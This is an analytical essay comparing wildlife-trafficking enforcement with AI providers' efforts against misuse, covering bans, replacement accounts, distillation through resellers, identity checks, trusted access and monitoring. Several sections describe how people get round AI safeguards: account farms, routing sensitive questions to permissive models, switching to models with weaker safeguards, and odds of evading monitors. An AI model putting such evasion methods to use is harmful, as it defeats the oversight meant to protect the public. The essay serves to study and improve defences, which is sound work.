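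Someone who switches to an open-weight model to avoid leaving a record already loses almost nothing on easy tasks, such as writing scam messages. They lose more if they are attempting a difficult intrusion or lack the skill to notice a weaker model's mistakes. Running the largest open-weight models also takes expensive hardware or a rented server, and the company renting out the server may have its own rules and records.

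### Going private without an audience

An AI user loses less by going private than a wildlife seller does, because the user doesn't need an audience. In the earlier example, moving to a closed group cut the seller's sales from 20 to 12, since fewer strangers could see the goods. Someone who runs a model at home loses no customers and doesn't have to teach anyone a code or admit anyone to a group. An investigator can try to join a closed group, but has no equivalent way to observe how someone uses a model on a private computer.

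The wildlife comparison works better for intermediaries. Dozens of researchers had to learn that the life-sciences platform existed, and its developers had to find resellers and partners. Such a service has to be visible to potential customers, which gives investigators a chance to find it too. Fraudsters and propagandists also need to reach other people, even if they write their messages with a private model, so email services, social networks and banks may be able to detect them when an AI provider can't.

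The platform's developers went to considerable trouble to regain access to Claude even though they could have downloaded an open-weight model, which suggests the stronger model was worth the effort to them. But Anthropic can observe only the people who keep using its services. It cannot tell from its records whether someone who left has moved to a private model or given up. Similarly, an outside monitor cannot tell whether a wildlife seller has moved entirely to private messages or stopped selling.

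## Replacing banned accounts, and checks on who the user is

A ban costs an offender whatever it takes to get back to where they were. Some people need only a new account, which can sell for a few cents, while others lose a reputation that took years to build:

cost of a ban = price of a working account + earnings lost during the interruption + earnings lost until people trust the new account as much as the old one

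In an invented example, a wildlife seller with good reviews earns $200 a week. After a ban, the seller buys a new account for $25 and starts again without reviews, and weekly earnings climb steadily from zero back to $200 over ten weeks. The seller loses about $1,000 in sales on top of the $25. A fraudster who uses an AI model to write scam messages also pays $25 for a new account, but the model's answers are as good on the first day as they were before the ban.

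Reviews matter to sellers because buyers send money to a stranger and can hardly complain to the police if nothing arrives. An AI user doesn't have to win anyone's trust this way. Sellers can keep part of their reputation after a ban, though. Regular customers who have a dealer's phone number can follow the dealer to a new page, and some of the Chinese ivory dealers described earlier had set up backup accounts.

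### Wildlife sellers after a removal

The wildlife trade researcher Chris Shepherd said in the Eco-Business article that traffickers quickly open a new account or group when Facebook removes the old one. Shepherd couldn't imagine anyone leaving the trade because of a deleted post. This is an opinion based on long experience of the trade rather than a measurement of how often sellers return.

Gray and Haysom repeat a figure that seems to provide one. They say more than half of the Facebook pages and groups for selling animals date from after March 2018, when the company joined the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online. The figure appears to come from *Two Clicks Away* (2020), a study by the Alliance to Counter Crime Online, a network of campaigners and academics. Its researchers searched Facebook in four languages between March and September 2020 and found 473 pages, which anyone can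 see, and 281 groups, some of them closed. More than half of the pages and just under half of the groups (140) were created after Facebook joined the coalition.

The groups found in the study had appeared at a rate of about 16 a year before Facebook joined and 56 a year afterwards. But a search in 2020 can find only groups that still exist. During the study, which lasted about six months, 23 of the 281 groups disappeared. If groups had always closed at that rate, and people had opened the same number every year since 2009, about 40% of the surviving groups would date from after March 2018. The researchers added groups throughout the study, so they may have watched the average group for only half of it, in which case the figure would be about 54%. The data are therefore consistent with either a moderate increase in new groups or no increase.

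Creation dates also don't show who opened a page. Some owners may have been banned sellers, but others were probably new to Facebook. The company began offering free mobile access in Vietnam in 2017, the year Vietnamese wildlife pages started to multiply.

By October 2020, 146 of the 473 pages had disappeared, though it is unclear whether Facebook or the owners took them down. The missing pages had averaged about 970 likes, and the remaining ones about 3,700. An owner loses little when a small page disappears, and can rebuild even a large audience fairly quickly. One closed group based in Lahore, Pakistan, gained 20,430 members in about 13 months, or 51 a day. At that pace, a group of average size could replace its members in a little over three months, although most groups probably grow more slowly.

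### What a new account costs

Twitter carried out a mass ban while researchers were buying accounts from the merchants it affected. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought more than 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account, and merchants filled 70% of orders within a day.

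The researchers trained a classifier on regularities in how each merchant registered accounts, such as naming patterns. It matched several million accounts, including many that merchants had not yet sold. Twitter suspended them, which the researchers estimate disabled 95% of the fraudulent accounts these merchants had registered. The researchers then bought 14,067 more accounts, and 90% arrived suspended. Two weeks later they bought another 6,879, and 54% arrived suspended.

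Asking prices hardly changed, but buyers were getting fewer working accounts for their money:

price of a working account = asking price ÷ share of accounts that work

At four cents per account, buyers paid 40 cents for each one that worked just after the suspensions, and less than nine cents two weeks later. Some merchants promised to replace dead accounts, so they would have borne part of the cost. Twitter had wiped out the merchants' stock, but they could still create more accounts. Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would require making registration more expensive and catching fraudulent accounts as they signed up.

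Platforms can make registration more expensive by asking for a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. The index covers more than 500 platforms, and the prices below are averages for the year to July 2025.

| What the buyer gets | Price |
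|---|---|
| Twitter account, 2012–13 | $0.04 (median) |
| Facebook account without phone verification, 2012–13 | $0.10 |
| Facebook account with phone verification, 2012–13 | $0.45–1.50 |
| One text-message verification, UK | $0.10 |
| One text-message verification, US | $0.26 |
| One text-message verification, Australia | $3.24 |
| One text-message verification, Japan | $4.93 |

The Facebook prices are what merchants advertised, and the researchers didn't buy any accounts to see if they worked. The Cambridge prices cover only the text message, which may fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At a 21% success rate, a working verification costs almost five times the asking price.

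Verifications cost more in Japan and Australia because of the price of SIM cards and rules on photo identification. Those rules protect a platform only if offenders need a local number. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' numbers, and verification prices for the two apps rose by an average of 15% and 12% respectively in the month before national elections, probably because influence campaigns were buying local numbers. The team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered with a foreign number can pass as local. AI providers are in much the same position as Facebook, because nobody else sees a user's number and an offender can buy the cheapest one that the provider accepts.

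A provider could also make established accounts more valuable, for example by giving new accounts lower limits until they have had months of ordinary use. A banned AI user would then lose something of value, much as a banned seller loses reviews. But merchants were already selling months-old Twitter accounts in 2012, because Twitter needed stronger evidence to suspend an older account than a new one. Waiting periods wouldn't end this trade, but they would raise prices because merchants would have to keep accounts in stock.

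### One customer with thousands of accounts

A large organisation can treat replacing banned accounts as a routine expense. Anthropic says Chinese AI companies did this in campaigns to distil Claude. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. It is a standard technique, but Anthropic objects to rivals using it on Claude secretly and without permission.

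The largest campaign came from people affiliated with Alibaba, according to Anthropic. They had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million a day.

Text messages for 5,000 accounts would cost $1,300 at the average American price in the Cambridge index, and less than $25,000 even at the Japanese price. The accounts also needed payment cards and connections that hid the users' locations, which probably cost more than the messages. These costs are small for a company of Alibaba's size. A ban caused little delay because a second pool of accounts was ready.

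Having many accounts also makes heavy use less obvious. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so a per-account limit would have had to be very low to catch this activity.

Providers can respond by banning linked accounts together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes banning clusters of accounts, including one behind a fake dating agency that was probably run from Cambodia. Banning a whole cluster keeps the operator from shifting work between its accounts, but it doesn't affect reserve accounts that the provider hasn't found.

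Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. In an earlier letter to American officials, it accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign involving nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times asked about that accusation, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that such allegations are meant to hold back Chinese technology and that distillation is common throughout the industry.

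China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar American accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model and argued that companies in both countries commonly use distillation. The statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, predates Anthropic's September report and doesn't address the account figures in it. Fortune (2026) noted Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic's complaint is fair, but not to whether the accounts existed.

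### Resellers

Anthropic reports that Chinese AI companies generally reach Claude through resellers. These services open thousands of accounts under false identities with fake or stolen payment cards, or use access keys stolen from real customers. Resellers can also spread the cost of a ban across their customers. If one account serves 12 customers and a replacement costs $25, the reseller can recover that by charging each one about $2, and the customers may not notice that anything happened.

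The relay mentioned in the previous section, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers, shows how supply can continue after a ban. Its operator opened the account with a randomly generated email address and started using the account shortly afterwards. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxy connections shared with an account farm it had already banned, so at least some of the farm's equipment was apparently still in use.

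Like a wildlife seller, and unlike a lone AI user, a reseller needs customers to trust its service. They can go elsewhere if it keeps failing, so a reseller that is banned often could lose business as well as accounts. But some resellers also make money by saving customers' conversations and selling them to AI developers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such records, and another developer, MiniMax, set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

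Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi and hadn't chosen a reseller. One customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably linked to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person. Checking the Claude account holder's identity would have revealed nothing about this customer.

### Identity checks after a warning sign

Accounts are cheap to replace, but people are not, so a provider can make bans more effective by linking each account to a person. Anthropic does this selectively:

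1. Its systems look for signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country where the company doesn't offer Claude.
2. When they find such signs, they can require the user to verify their identity in order to keep access.
3. Anthropic bans accounts that fail to do so.

To see why a provider might not check everyone, suppose that it has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to offenders. Its warning signs pick out 90% of the offenders and 1% of the honest users. When the provider asks for identification, 95% of honest users and 20% of offenders pass. The numbers are invented:

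| Policy | Offenders removed | Honest users removed | Honest users removed per offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every flagged account | 900 | about 100,000 | 111 |
| Check flagged accounts only | 720 | about 5,000 | 7 |
| Check every account | 800 | about 500,000 | 625 |

Checking everyone's identity removes slightly more offenders than checking only flagged accounts, but it shuts out a hundred times as many honest users. The number of offenders removed depends heavily on how easily they can borrow or buy an identity. If 80% of offenders could pass the check, checking flagged accounts would remove only 180 of them and still shut out 5,000 honest users.

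An identity check is most useful when a banned user tries to return. Someone who has lost an account under their own name needs another person's identity to open the next one, but only if the provider keeps a record of the people it has banned.

### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a provider blocks a capability for everyone and unlocks it for verified users. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from an AI safety organisation written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, explains in detail how this could work for biology:

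1. The developer removes sensitive biology from the training data of its ordinary model, so that most users get a model that knows little about the subject.
2. It offers a second model with that knowledge, at perhaps five times the price, to people who submit identification such as a passport.
3. Several monitoring models look for signs of bioterrorism, and human experts read the most suspicious exchanges.
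4. If the experts find evidence of it, the developer permanently bans the person and refers them to the FBI.

The monitors don't have to be very good if causing harm takes many questions. Suppose it takes 100, and the monitors and experts catch each harmful one with a probability of only 5%:

chance of catching the person = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 = 99.4%

The 99.4% chance of catching the person at least once would matter much less without an identity check. Over 100 questions, the system would catch them five times on average. If they received each answer before the review, they could buy a new $25 account each time they were caught and finish the project for an extra $125. An identity check could end the project the first time they were caught by keeping them from opening another account.

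The calculation is optimistic because these chances, like the clues discussed earlier, may not be independent. Redwood Research accepts that the design would fail against someone who could consistently get past both the model's refusals and the monitoring. The design is also weaker against someone who needs only a few answers, with a 23% chance of catching a person who needs five.

Redwood expected hacking capabilities to be harder to confine to a separate service, because a developer's main model would probably need the same skills for ordinary work. It also doubted that a company could demand identification from every customer of its main service, but acknowledged that bans might not work without identification. As a fallback, it proposed estimating the total damage from hacking and introducing identity checks if the damage passed a threshold.

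Anthropic divides access to its current models in a similar way. When it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it described them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's exemptions for vetted users, mentioned at the start, are another example.

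Verifying who a user is provides evidence that the text of a request can't provide. In an earlier example, a claim to have a client's permission multiplied the odds of misuse by only 1.2. If 90% of honest security testers could prove who employs them and 5% of intruders could pass the same check, passing it would divide the odds of misuse by 18.

In biology, deciding which institutions to trust may be harder than checking who the user is. The users in Anthropic's toxin cases were apparently real scientists working on national research programmes, and a passport check would only have confirmed this. Anthropic would still have had to decide whether to support research with both medical and military uses at an institution linked to a rival government.

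There is little public evidence yet on how well restricted access works. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the public. This is encouraging, but models with fewer users would probably attract fewer attempts anyway, and companies attempting distillation could get much of what they wanted from models that were easier to access.

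### Permits and verified sellers

The wildlife trade has long had a form of trusted access, in which dealers with permits may sell things across borders that other people may not. But a permit usually covers particular animals or goods, whereas an AI user with trusted access may send thousands of different requests. AI providers therefore have more reason to keep monitoring users after granting them access.

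Online sellers often ignore the permit system. Gray and Haysom found no evidence of permits or other documents in the adverts they studied. Some sellers offered to sell "without papers" for a higher price, which suggests that buyers would pay more to avoid the paperwork.

Seller verification has had a similar problem. By 2020 Facebook had banned trade in live animals except by verified vendors, according to TRAFFIC's *Offline and in the wild*. Yet GI-TOC's monitors later found thousands of wildlife adverts there, and people can still open an account or a closed group without being vetted. Trusted access to AI should be easier to enforce than seller verification because the provider can withhold the capability itself, which Facebook can't do with the animals.

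Eco-Business notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to verify sellers. Gray and Haysom call for checks on repeat sellers and the administrators of Facebook groups. Their proposal is closer to Anthropic's selective checks than to identifying everyone, and it would focus on people who would lose something if they had to start again.

### Stolen identities and honest users

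As identity checks make new accounts more expensive, stealing a verified one becomes more attractive. In a series of break-ins that Anthropic linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, attackers stole AI access keys from companies and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's account belonged to a real customer, so an identity check at registration would not have flagged it. Repeating the check when an account's behaviour suddenly changes could help. Practitioners interviewed for *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, said that verification checks and a second login step can dramatically reduce unauthorised access, but cause legitimate users some inconvenience.

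An offender can also pay someone to pass the check and hand over the account, or apply through a company whose real owner is hard to find. MiniMax's shell company, for example, had no obvious link to its parent. Offenders can forge documents too, and AI models can help them do it. OpenAI found that scammers posing as lawyers had used ChatGPT to create a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. A provider that accepts a picture of a card would need to confirm with the supposed issuer that the card is real.

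Identity checks reduce honest users' privacy, because a data breach or a government demand could connect their names to questions about an illness, a legal problem or a protest. Providers can limit this risk by storing identity documents separately from conversations and deleting them after the check, but they need to keep some record to recognise a person they have banned. Redwood suggested telling users of powerful models not to expect their queries to be private. Researchers at an institution might accept this more readily than someone asking about their own health.

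Some people with good reasons for wanting access will also fail the checks or never apply. A security researcher who works alone has no employer to vouch for them, and a small laboratory may not be able to pay five times the usual price. Scientists in unsupported countries can't qualify even if their work is harmless.

These losses are easier to justify in biology than in most other fields, because relatively few people need the most dangerous capabilities, many of them work for institutions that can confirm who they are, and a single success by an offender could be catastrophic. Trusted access is poorly suited to preventing scams, since scam messages resemble the ordinary emails that millions of people ask AI models to write, and checking users after a warning sign suits that problem better.

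Identity checks also make mistakes more serious. Thomas and colleagues estimated that only about 58 in every million Twitter suspensions were wrong, because just 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement and 93% of those requests came from fraudulent accounts. That estimate leaves out people who were wrongly suspended and didn't appeal, perhaps because opening another account was easier. Someone whom an AI provider has banned by name can't open another account. Redwood's proposal also considers temporary bans on a banned person's close associates, so one mistake could lock a whole research group out of the model it works with.

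## Moving to weaker services and to what the rules leave out

Someone banned or blocked by one company can try a company that checks less, or a product or request that the rules don't cover. The model of offenders' choices predicted both shifts, and wildlife traders and AI users make them. It is harder to show that enforcement causes them. A dealer may switch from tiger bone to lion bone because the police are looking for tiger, because tigers are scarce, or because buyers now want lion.

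### Lion and jaguar parts in place of tiger

China banned the sale of tiger bone and its use in medicine in 1993. Lion bone had no history in traditional Chinese medicine, but by 2005 there was evidence that traders were passing it off as tiger, and in 2007 poachers killed Asiatic lions in India to supply the same market. *The Lion's Share*, a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, cautiously attributes the switch to the ban and to fear of enforcement. But twelve years passed between the ban and the first evidence of substitution, and much else changed in that time.

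Scarcity is the main alternative explanation. The number of wild tigers has fallen from about 100,000 a century ago to between 3,700 and 5,500, according to TRAFFIC figures reported by Ng (2025) for the Associated Press. Yet authorities seized an average of nine tigers a month over five years, so dealers could still get them. The two explanations also overlap, because bans and seizures help make tiger hard to obtain.

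The label a dealer uses is a better clue to the motive. A dealer who sells lion bone as tiger is still advertising a banned product, so the substitution won't get the advert past a filter for the word "tiger". It does make supply easier, and it may give the dealer a defence against a tiger charge if a DNA test shows lion. Selling lion bone as lion means giving up any premium buyers would pay for tiger, which makes more sense if lion carries less legal risk.

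Monitors found lion canines in Thai Facebook groups for amulets, and GI-TOC's full trend report links them to a loophole in the rules on owning lions. That supports the enforcement explanation if the sellers say the teeth are from lions. But GI-TOC's summary (2025) attributes the trade in lion canines and Latin American jaguar parts to tiger products becoming less available. A United Nations report quoted in Down To Earth's *Lion, tiger & jaguar bone processing could shift* gives mixed motives, including adding to supply and confusing regulators.

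Tastes may be changing as well. The African Wildlife Foundation's *Demand for lion bones threatens Africa’s vulnerable big cat* calls the shortage of tiger a "popular hypothesis" and describes signs that some buyers, particularly in Vietnam, now seek out lion. If so, these buyers might keep buying lion even if tiger became easier to get.

South Africa provides a partial test of what happens when a substitute is also restricted. Its captive breeders could export lion skeletons under a quota until the government cut it to zero in 2019. Peter Lindsey, who studies lion poaching, said in Mongabay's *Poaching African lions for black market could pose existential threat* (2026) that this may have pushed the trade towards wild lions. However, the Mail & Guardian reported that the study Lindsey co-wrote says the effect of captive-bred supply on demand for wild lions "remains uncertain". Lindsey and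 Nicholson also found demand for lion parts within Africa, so a poached lion isn't necessarily replacing a tiger.

### Fish leather, stuffed animals and pills

The timing is clearer for leather boots. In 2016 CITES moved all pangolins to Appendix I, its list of species barred from international commercial trade. Mexico's recorded exports of pangolin leather declined, while its exports of leather from the pirarucu, a large Amazonian fish with a similar scale pattern, rose steeply up to 2023. The United States was the main buyer. CITES allows trade in pirarucu with permits.

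A fall in recorded pangolin exports is weak evidence, because smugglers don't report their shipments. The rise in pirarucu exports is more informative, because the ban didn't require anyone to buy fish leather instead. But GI-TOC doesn't compare pirarucu with leathers whose rules stayed the same, such as python. If exports of those grew just as fast, the pangolin ban would explain little of the rise. Some sellers pass off pirarucu boots as pangolin, and others still offer "pre-owned" pangolin boots under the code word "ant", so some buyers still want pangolin.

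GI-TOC also describes a shift from live animals to processed parts. Mexican authorities have little money and few staff for wildlife crime, and they concentrate on live animals. Facebook groups in Mexico offer mounted animals, skins and jewellery made from teeth and claws. Tanning damages DNA, so even an inspector holding the product may struggle to identify the species.

This is good evidence of a gap in enforcement, but it doesn't show that the gap drew sellers in. GI-TOC's Mexican team recorded its first advert in July 2025, so there is no earlier count to compare with, and the team also found live big cats for sale. A change in the law would provide a better test. In 2016 Mexico tightened its rules on ivory but didn't approve similar changes for leather and taxidermy. If rules affect what sellers offer, ivory adverts should have declined relative to adverts for leather and taxidermy.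 Monitors were still finding ivory figurines in 2025, which suggests that the tighter rules had limited effect.

Processing rhino horn can also be profitable in itself. Some North Korean medicinal pills list rhino horn as an ingredient, at 0.12 grams a pill. Boxes of six sell abroad for $300 to $600, or about $420 to $830 per gram of horn, compared with about $11 to $22 per gram wholesale. The price also covers other ingredients and retail costs, and no published laboratory test confirms that the pills contain horn. Still, a margin close to that would give traders a reason to turn horn into pills even if nobody policed the raw material.

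Other sellers don't need to move, because the rules never covered them. *Endangered shark trophies dominate the online wildlife trade, study finds* (Mongabay, 2025) describes a study of online listings for threatened species. Nearly half of the listings were for endangered species, and nearly two thirds were for shark products, mainly jaws. Most of the trade was legal.

### Movement between platforms

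Bohnett (2026), in *One way AI won't ruin the world*, writes that traffickers change messaging platforms when enforcement pressure increases, but gives no data. GI-TOC's counts seem to show sellers leaving Facebook. Facebook's share of wildlife adverts was about 95% in the monitoring report for the period ending in January 2025, 84% in the running total to August 2025, and 74% in the running total to March 2026. If the two totals belong to one continuous count, Facebook had about 60% of the adverts found in the seven months to March 2026.

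However, GI-TOC expanded from three monitoring teams to ten in 2025, and the new teams covered places where sellers also use other sites. Thailand accounted for 59% of adverts up to August 2025. If other countries contributed more after that, Facebook's share could have fallen even if no sellers moved. To measure whether sellers are moving, researchers would need to follow the same countries and platforms over time.

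Two teams did report sellers changing platforms. In South Asia, sellers were moving from Facebook to YouTube, where some channels show children with live parrots and tortoises and invite viewers to subscribe for more information. In Cameroon, traders were moving to sites for wholesale buyers. But the Cameroon team had found only 50 adverts in its first seven weeks, and GI-TOC doesn't link either move to a particular crackdown.

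Sellers concentrate where moderation seems weakest. One of the GI-TOC researchers told Eco-Business that e-commerce sites seem more willing than Facebook to remove illegal listings. Most of Facebook's moderation was in English, but only 12% of the posts in question were, so a seller could escape much of it by writing in their own language. But Facebook also has a huge audience, and sellers might choose it for that reason even if its moderation were as strict as other sites'.

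### AI users who changed models

One AI case offers much more direct evidence of motive. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. It first targeted Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but gave up on it after the safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

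That account comes from a competitor, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned the employees' reasons. How much Zhipu lost is also unclear. Zhipu took its training material mainly from the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the answers. Zhipu's earlier model, GLM-5.2, had already matched Opus 4.6 on a set of hacking tasks, so Zhipu may have had little left to learn from Opus 4.6. If the other company's model was about as good as Fable, Anthropic protected its own product without slowing Zhipu much.

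A second case looks more like a success. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan bird flu work that could have made the virus more dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. That is the company's own estimate, and the researcher evidently found the help useful enough to continue for weeks.

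Switching can also be automatic. The life-sciences platform's software chose a model for each question and sent sensitive ones to more permissive models, so customers could keep using Claude for everything else. A test run before each release failed if a sensitive question reached Claude.

OpenAI has seen people use several companies' models too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video models apparently made by other companies. It also describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and asked it what further work they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they did so. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work.

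Much of this may be an ordinary division of labour, since honest businesses that haven't been blocked also use one model for text and another for video. A stronger sign of displacement is that OpenAI disrupted an influence operation in 2024 and later linked its operator to another operation, which Anthropic exposed in 2025. The order of events fits a move from ChatGPT to Claude, but the operator may have used both from the start.

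### Requests that the classifier wasn't built to catch

The toxin researchers described earlier didn't need to change models or providers, because Anthropic had built its classifier for other threats. Nothing in the cases suggests that they chose their subjects to avoid the classifier, and they may have planned the same research before it existed.

The loss of protection can be greater here than when someone falls back on a weaker model. A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, so the classifiers didn't intervene, although the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to keep it dangerous. This customer got much more help than the bird flu researcher, who used weak models.

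Companies can close some gaps once they find them. Anthropic recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and says its investigations of weapons projects have informed its safeguards. Similarly, a marketplace can add a species to its filter after finding it on sale.

AI models also vary in how well they guard against wildlife crime itself. In *Assessing safeguards against the illegal wildlife trade on AI platforms*, published in *Conservation Biology*, David Roberts, who worked on the ivory code word study, and Jason Nurse tested AI platforms with requests related to threatened and illegally traded wildlife and examined how users might get around the safeguards. Miller (2026) summarises the results for the University of Kent in *AI platforms offer promise in limiting the illegal wildlife trade*. Gemini did best, closely followed by DeepSeek, Grok and ChatGPT,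 and overall the platforms did better than a standard Google search. But a ranking doesn't show how often even the best platform failed, and some answers linked to websites that may have been selling wildlife illegally.

Safeguards were strongest for popular animals such as tigers, chimpanzees and slow lorises, and weakest for corals, tarantulas and orchids. Roberts suggested that this may reflect public and political interest, because the models learn from material on the internet. Part of the difference could also be reasonable, because almost any offer of a pet chimpanzee should raise suspicion, while nurseries legally sell orchids they have grown. A model that refused to discuss buying orchids would mostly turn away gardeners. Comparing how models respond to requests for nursery-grown and wild-collected orchids would help distinguish the two explanations.

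Other evidence suggests that plants are easy to overlook. Soriano-Redondo, Alwasiti and their co-authors searched five digital platforms for 156 species from the Philippines and narrowed 1.47 million posts to about 5,000 relevant ones. When people checked the results, the balance shifted from animals towards plants. A company that set its priorities from the unchecked results would have given plants too little attention.

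Weak safeguards for tarantulas probably don't attract many displaced tiger buyers, because few people who want a tiger will accept a tarantula instead. Those weak safeguards matter more for the tarantula trade itself. Buyers are more likely to switch between close equivalents, such as tiger and lion teeth. Safeguards also have gaps outside the wildlife trade. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026) describes an investigation in which reporters gave five chatbots six prompts about unlicensed British casinos and could get all five to recommend illegal ones.

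### What blocking the best model achieves

Pushing an offender to a weaker model reduces the help they get, as it apparently did for the bird flu researcher. It can also let the provider keep monitoring them. Anthropic could study that researcher's plans because the researcher kept using Claude, and it would have learned much less if every Claude model had refused.

But the benefit shrinks as weaker models improve. Suppose that on an invented scale of ability, the guarded model scores 60, the best alternative scores 40, and both gain 15 points a year:

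| Ability the task needs | Guarded model reaches it | Alternative reaches it | What blocking achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Already | Already | Nothing |
| 50 | Already | In 8 months | Another 8 months of protection |
| 70 | In 8 months | In 24 months | 16 months of protection, starting in 8 months |

The alternative stays 20 points behind throughout, but it eventually becomes good enough for any task whose difficulty is fixed, such as writing a scam email that fools its reader, and the gap then stops mattering. Breaking into a company may be different, because the company's defenders can use the best models too. If their work raises the ability an intruder needs by 15 points a year, a model 20 points behind the guarded one never reaches that level.

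The alternative could be an open-weight model or the same company's older or smaller model. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the bird flu researcher moved to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic put lighter safeguards on some of its 2025 models because tests showed that those models were far from being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology. A company has to repeat those tests when it releases a better small model, because even its weakest model may become capable enough to cause harm.

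One company's safeguards have limited effect when users can switch to a competitor's service. Wildlife marketplaces face the same problem, which is one reason for the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online. AI companies already share some findings about offenders, but Zhipu's switch shows that their safeguards still differed enough to be worth comparing.

### Why wider rules block more harmless work

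Toxin research is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and beneficial uses. A company could respond to the toxin cases by blocking all of it, but as a rule gets wider, a larger share of the requests it covers comes from people doing ordinary science.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider receives 1,000 requests about known biological weapons, of which 20 are harmful, and 100,000 about other toxins, of which 30 are harmful. Its classifier recognises both subjects perfectly and blocks every request about a subject the rule covers:

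| Rule | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons only | 20 | 980 | 49 |
| Added by including other toxins | 30 | 99,970 | about 3,300 |
| Both together | 50 | 100,950 | about 2,000 |

The wider rule stops more than twice as much harm, but it blocks about a hundred times as much harmless work, even though the classifier never misidentifies the subject. A more selective classifier could look for signs of a harmful purpose. If it allowed 90% of the harmless requests about other toxins, but also half of the harmful ones because the users claimed a medical aim, it would still block about 670 harmless requests for each harmful one.

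As with trusted access, such losses are easier to justify for preventing a pandemic than for preventing scams. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the malicious activity it sees falls in a "gray zone" that includes translating text, modifying code and creating websites. Rules broad enough to cover all of these tasks would make a general-purpose model almost useless.

One of the easier choices for marketplaces would be to ban the teeth and bones of all big cats. This would put tiger and lion parts under the same rule and inconvenience relatively few legitimate sellers. A ban on all exotic leather would make it harder to sell pangolin as something else, but it would also hurt lawful dealers, including communities in Brazil that fish for pirarucu under official management plans.

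Since Fable 5, Anthropic has restricted a broad range of dual-use biology on its strongest models, which makes trusted access more important. Honest scientists whom Fable refuses can still take some questions to a weaker Claude model, so false positives do less harm. But someone hiding a harmful purpose can do the same, so the restriction protects less as the weaker model becomes more useful to those scientists.

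## How to measure whether enforcement reduced the abuse

A company knows how many listings it removed or accounts it banned. To judge whether enforcement reduced the abuse, it also needs to know how much abuse it missed and how much moved elsewhere, which its removal records don't include. Outsiders can estimate some of this by sampling sellers, testing how platforms respond to reports, or comparing platforms over time.

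### Why removal totals mislead

The Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online publishes running totals of what its members have blocked or removed. Subtracting each total from the next gives approximate monthly rates:

| Period | Blocked or removed | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 to early 2020 | 3.3 million | 140,000 |
| Early 2020 to autumn 2021 | 8.3 million | 460,000 |
| Autumn 2021 to September 2024 | 12.5 million | 350,000 |
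| September 2024 to December 2025 | 39.2 million | 2.6 million |

The rate rose more than sevenfold in the last period. The Coalition credits the increase largely to new AI detection at companies such as Alibaba and Meta. Growing membership can't explain it, because the Coalition had fewer members in 2025 than in 2021.

The cause of the earlier rise is less clear. Mongabay's *Coalition against online wildlife trafficking shares little evidence of success* (2022), an independent analysis, attributes it mainly to the coalition's growth from 18 members to 47. Crawford Allan of TRAFFIC, quoted by WWF, attributed it to both more wildlife on sale and better detection. Members have also changed how they count. Many collected no separate figures for wildlife in 2018, and the recent totals include suspected sellers as well as listings.

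A removal total combines two unknowns:

removals = illegal listings posted × share that the company finds and removes

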